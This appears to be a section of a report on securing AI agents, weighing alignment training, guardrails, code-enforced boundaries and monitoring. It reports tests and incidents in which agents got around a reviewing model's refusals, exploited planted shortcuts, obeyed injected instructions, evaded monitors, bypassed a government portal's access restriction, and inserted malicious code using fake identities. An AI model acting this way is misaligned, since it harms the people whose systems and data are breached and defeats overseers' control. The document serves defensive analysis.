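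OpenAI tested similar situations by having agents work with email, messaging, sales and project software. The instructions were ambiguous, some files looked alike and the permissions were complicated, but each task had a safe way to finish it. The following rates are for harmful outcomes that nobody had asked for:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol with confirmation policy | Astra with confirmation policy |
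|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

The confirmation policy is text that tells the model when to ask its user for approval, so no code enforces it. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, so the rates should be lower in ordinary work.

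The better-trained model did less than a fifth as much harm as its predecessor with the same tools and permissions. A payment rule in code could have stopped the unauthorised transactions by requiring approval for every purchase. This kind of rule would have been much less useful against disclosures, where the agent has to judge whether the content suits the recipient. The written policy apparently didn't reduce Astra's disclosures either, which suggests that the model didn't recognise that it should ask first.

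A deployer could forbid all messages that contain customer data, but then the sales agent couldn't do its job. FlowSeal relies on a guardrail instead. If boundaries replaced training and guardrails, agents would have to give up most work that requires discretion.

Srikumar and Nguyen raise the related objection that limits built into a system depend on its designers predicting how it will fail, so a deployer also needs monitoring for failures that nobody predicted. The sales agent's designer, for example, would have to imagine every unwise but permitted email.

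### Agents that look for gaps

The argument about repeated attempts can also count against boundaries, because sometimes the agent itself makes the attempts. A capable agent that can't finish its task may try a different tool, account or route through the network. Hundreds of agents that share what they learn are far more likely to find a flaw than one agent that tries ten routes, as happened in the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI attributes partly to alignment.

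How often agents try is therefore a security property in itself, and training affects it. OpenAI measured this in several tests without its production safeguards:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by a second model that reviews risky commands | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way after a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted shortcut during extremely hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
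| Followed improper instructions from a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |

When the reviewing model refused a command, Sol mostly tried a similar one. More worryingly, in 0.3% of runs it exploited a mistake in how the review was set up. The warnings mostly concerned minor issues, and OpenAI thinks its other controls would have stopped many of the workarounds. Still, a boundary needs to be much stronger if 64% of runs try to get around it than if 19% do.

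OpenAI developed the tests on refusals and warnings after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have learned those particular tests. The hacking test, which OpenAI wrote in response to the intrusion, covers only two planted targets. OpenAI acknowledges that observing no attacks doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere, and that a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In a less artificial comparison, which simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

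Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes a similar claim, describing the model as much less likely than recent ones to act outside its limits. But Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared in its coding and computer-use tests. According to UA.News, Gray Swan's later tests found that the rate at which models cheat on a task by exploiting gaps in the scoring ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Deployers therefore can't assume that a recent model will avoid exploiting gaps.

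Alignment training and trust boundaries depend on each other. Training reduces how often agents test a boundary, and the boundary limits what an agent can do when training fails. Each refused call also leaves a log entry that somebody can act on.

### Two cases of detection

A log can't prevent harm unless a person or program acts on it. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine describes two recent cases with very different outcomes, but it reports both secondhand, so some details may be inaccurate.

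During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to approve the code. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

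In the other case, an OpenAI agent was researching what the Australian government spends on medicines. On 18 June, it found a way around a government portal's access restriction and read files that weren't public. Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare, was not told until 10 September, 84 days later.

Three differences could explain this. AISI itself ran the test, watched the traffic and could shut the system down, whereas in Australia one organisation ran the agent and another ran the portal. AISI also had a clear signal, since a test system has little reason to send data through Tor, while a request for a government file looks much like any other web traffic. And AISI's staff were testing a potentially dangerous agent, so they had reason to take an alert seriously.

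The two dates alone don't establish Infosecurity Magazine's view that the Australian delay was a failure to notice what the agent had done. If OpenAI discovered the access in September, its monitoring was slow, but if it knew much earlier, the delay was in reporting and better monitoring wouldn't have helped. Either way, the agency lost 12 weeks in which it could have fixed the portal and checked what else the agent had read.

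Neither case shows that monitoring prevents incidents. AISI's alert limited the harm, but it came when data was already leaving the system. The portal's access restriction was another boundary that needed a second layer, because the agent got past it.

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its own security tests and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The transcripts let Anthropic establish what had happened and notify people, but they had not helped stop the intrusions because nobody had checked them for this kind of behaviour at the time.

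### What it costs to review actions as they happen

Checking everything with a language model used to be expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for detecting policy violations initially added 23% to the cost of running its models. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a cheap check on all traffic and a thorough one only on what the cheap check flagged. The added cost is

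cost = a + f × b

where a is the cost of the cheap check, b the cost of the thorough one and f the share of traffic that gets both. With invented values of 0.5% for a, 23% for b and 2% for f, the total is just under 1%. The saving has a price, since an attack that gets past the cheap check never reaches the thorough one.

OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power, though it gives no figure. Its monitors read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Reading the reasoning may become less reliable, because OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when instructed to. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't establish how often it would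 do so unprompted. Still, the trend is a reason to rely more on checking an agent's actions than on reading its reasoning.

Monitoring agents costs more in staff than in computing. Srikumar and Nguyen note that security teams already receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. If a firm's agents made 100,000 harmless tool calls a day and 1.2% of them raised a false alert, the rate in tests of Aegis, staff would have 1,200 false alerts to review. At five minutes each, this would take 100 hours, the full working day of 12 or 13 people. Halving the number of false alerts would halve that time, but using faster computers wouldn't reduce it.

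The work also requires judgement, not just knowing how to sort security alerts. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank that uses agents to check new clients, a reviewer may have to decide whether the agent rejected someone for a defensible reason or discriminated against them.

Assaraf found that requiring approval for every action on a live system made agents "nearly useless" during emergencies, when they needed to look things up quickly. His company now lets agents read within an approved scope, checks reversible changes more strictly and asks a person about irreversible ones. This is sensible and also reduces approval fatigue. But it depends on classifying actions correctly, and reading isn't always harmless, as shown by the case in Australia, where the agent only read files.

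### Which failures each measure can stop

The following table compares the measures on failures from this and earlier sections. "Records" includes both traces and the provenance of memory entries.

| Failure | Alignment training | Guardrails | Boundaries in code | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice contains hidden instructions to pay a thief | Usually stops it | Often stop it | Stop it if the labels and rules cover the payment | Show where the account number came from |
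| An invoice contains a false account number but no instructions | Rarely helps, since nothing looks hostile | Rarely help | Stop it if account numbers must come from a trusted source | Help people find and remove copies in memory |
| An agent sends a permitted recipient too much information | Often stops it | Sometimes stop it | Rarely help without blocking useful messages | Show what the agent disclosed |
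| An agent misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong files | Often stops it | Sometimes stop it | Limit which files it can reach, or allow it to undo the change | Show what it deleted |
| An agent looks for a way around a refusal | Makes this less common | May detect it | Stop it unless there is a gap | Allow someone to notice the attempts |
| A deployer denies that its agent acted without approval | No help | No help | Can require a grant that others can verify | Settle the dispute if a second party kept them |

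Layers of defense help most when they fail for different reasons. If an attack has a 2% chance of fooling the agent and a guardrail independently misses 10% of such attacks, the chance of getting past both is 0.2%. But if the guardrail is a similar model and is fooled by the same text, that chance could stay close to 2%. A rule that checks the account number against a spreadsheet doesn't read the text, so the attacker has to defeat it in another way. The rule therefore complements a trained model better than a second filter would, at least for actions that a rule can describe.

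Stopping some attacks takes a record of where data came from, a rule that uses that record and a person who checks. Suppose an attacker takes over a real supplier's email account and sends a polite request to update its bank details. A good model and a filter may both fail to flag it. A rule can hold the payment because the new account number came from an email, but a legitimate change of bank would trigger the same rule. Somebody therefore has to call the supplier on a known phone number, and they will only do so if the approval request shows where the account number came from.

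An agent that keeps looking for a flaw in its sandbox requires a different combination of measures. Training can make it less likely to look. A second boundary can contain it if it finds a flaw in the first, and a monitor outside its control can raise an alert. A person on call then needs the authority to stop the run and must be willing to do so before knowing for certain what the agent is doing.
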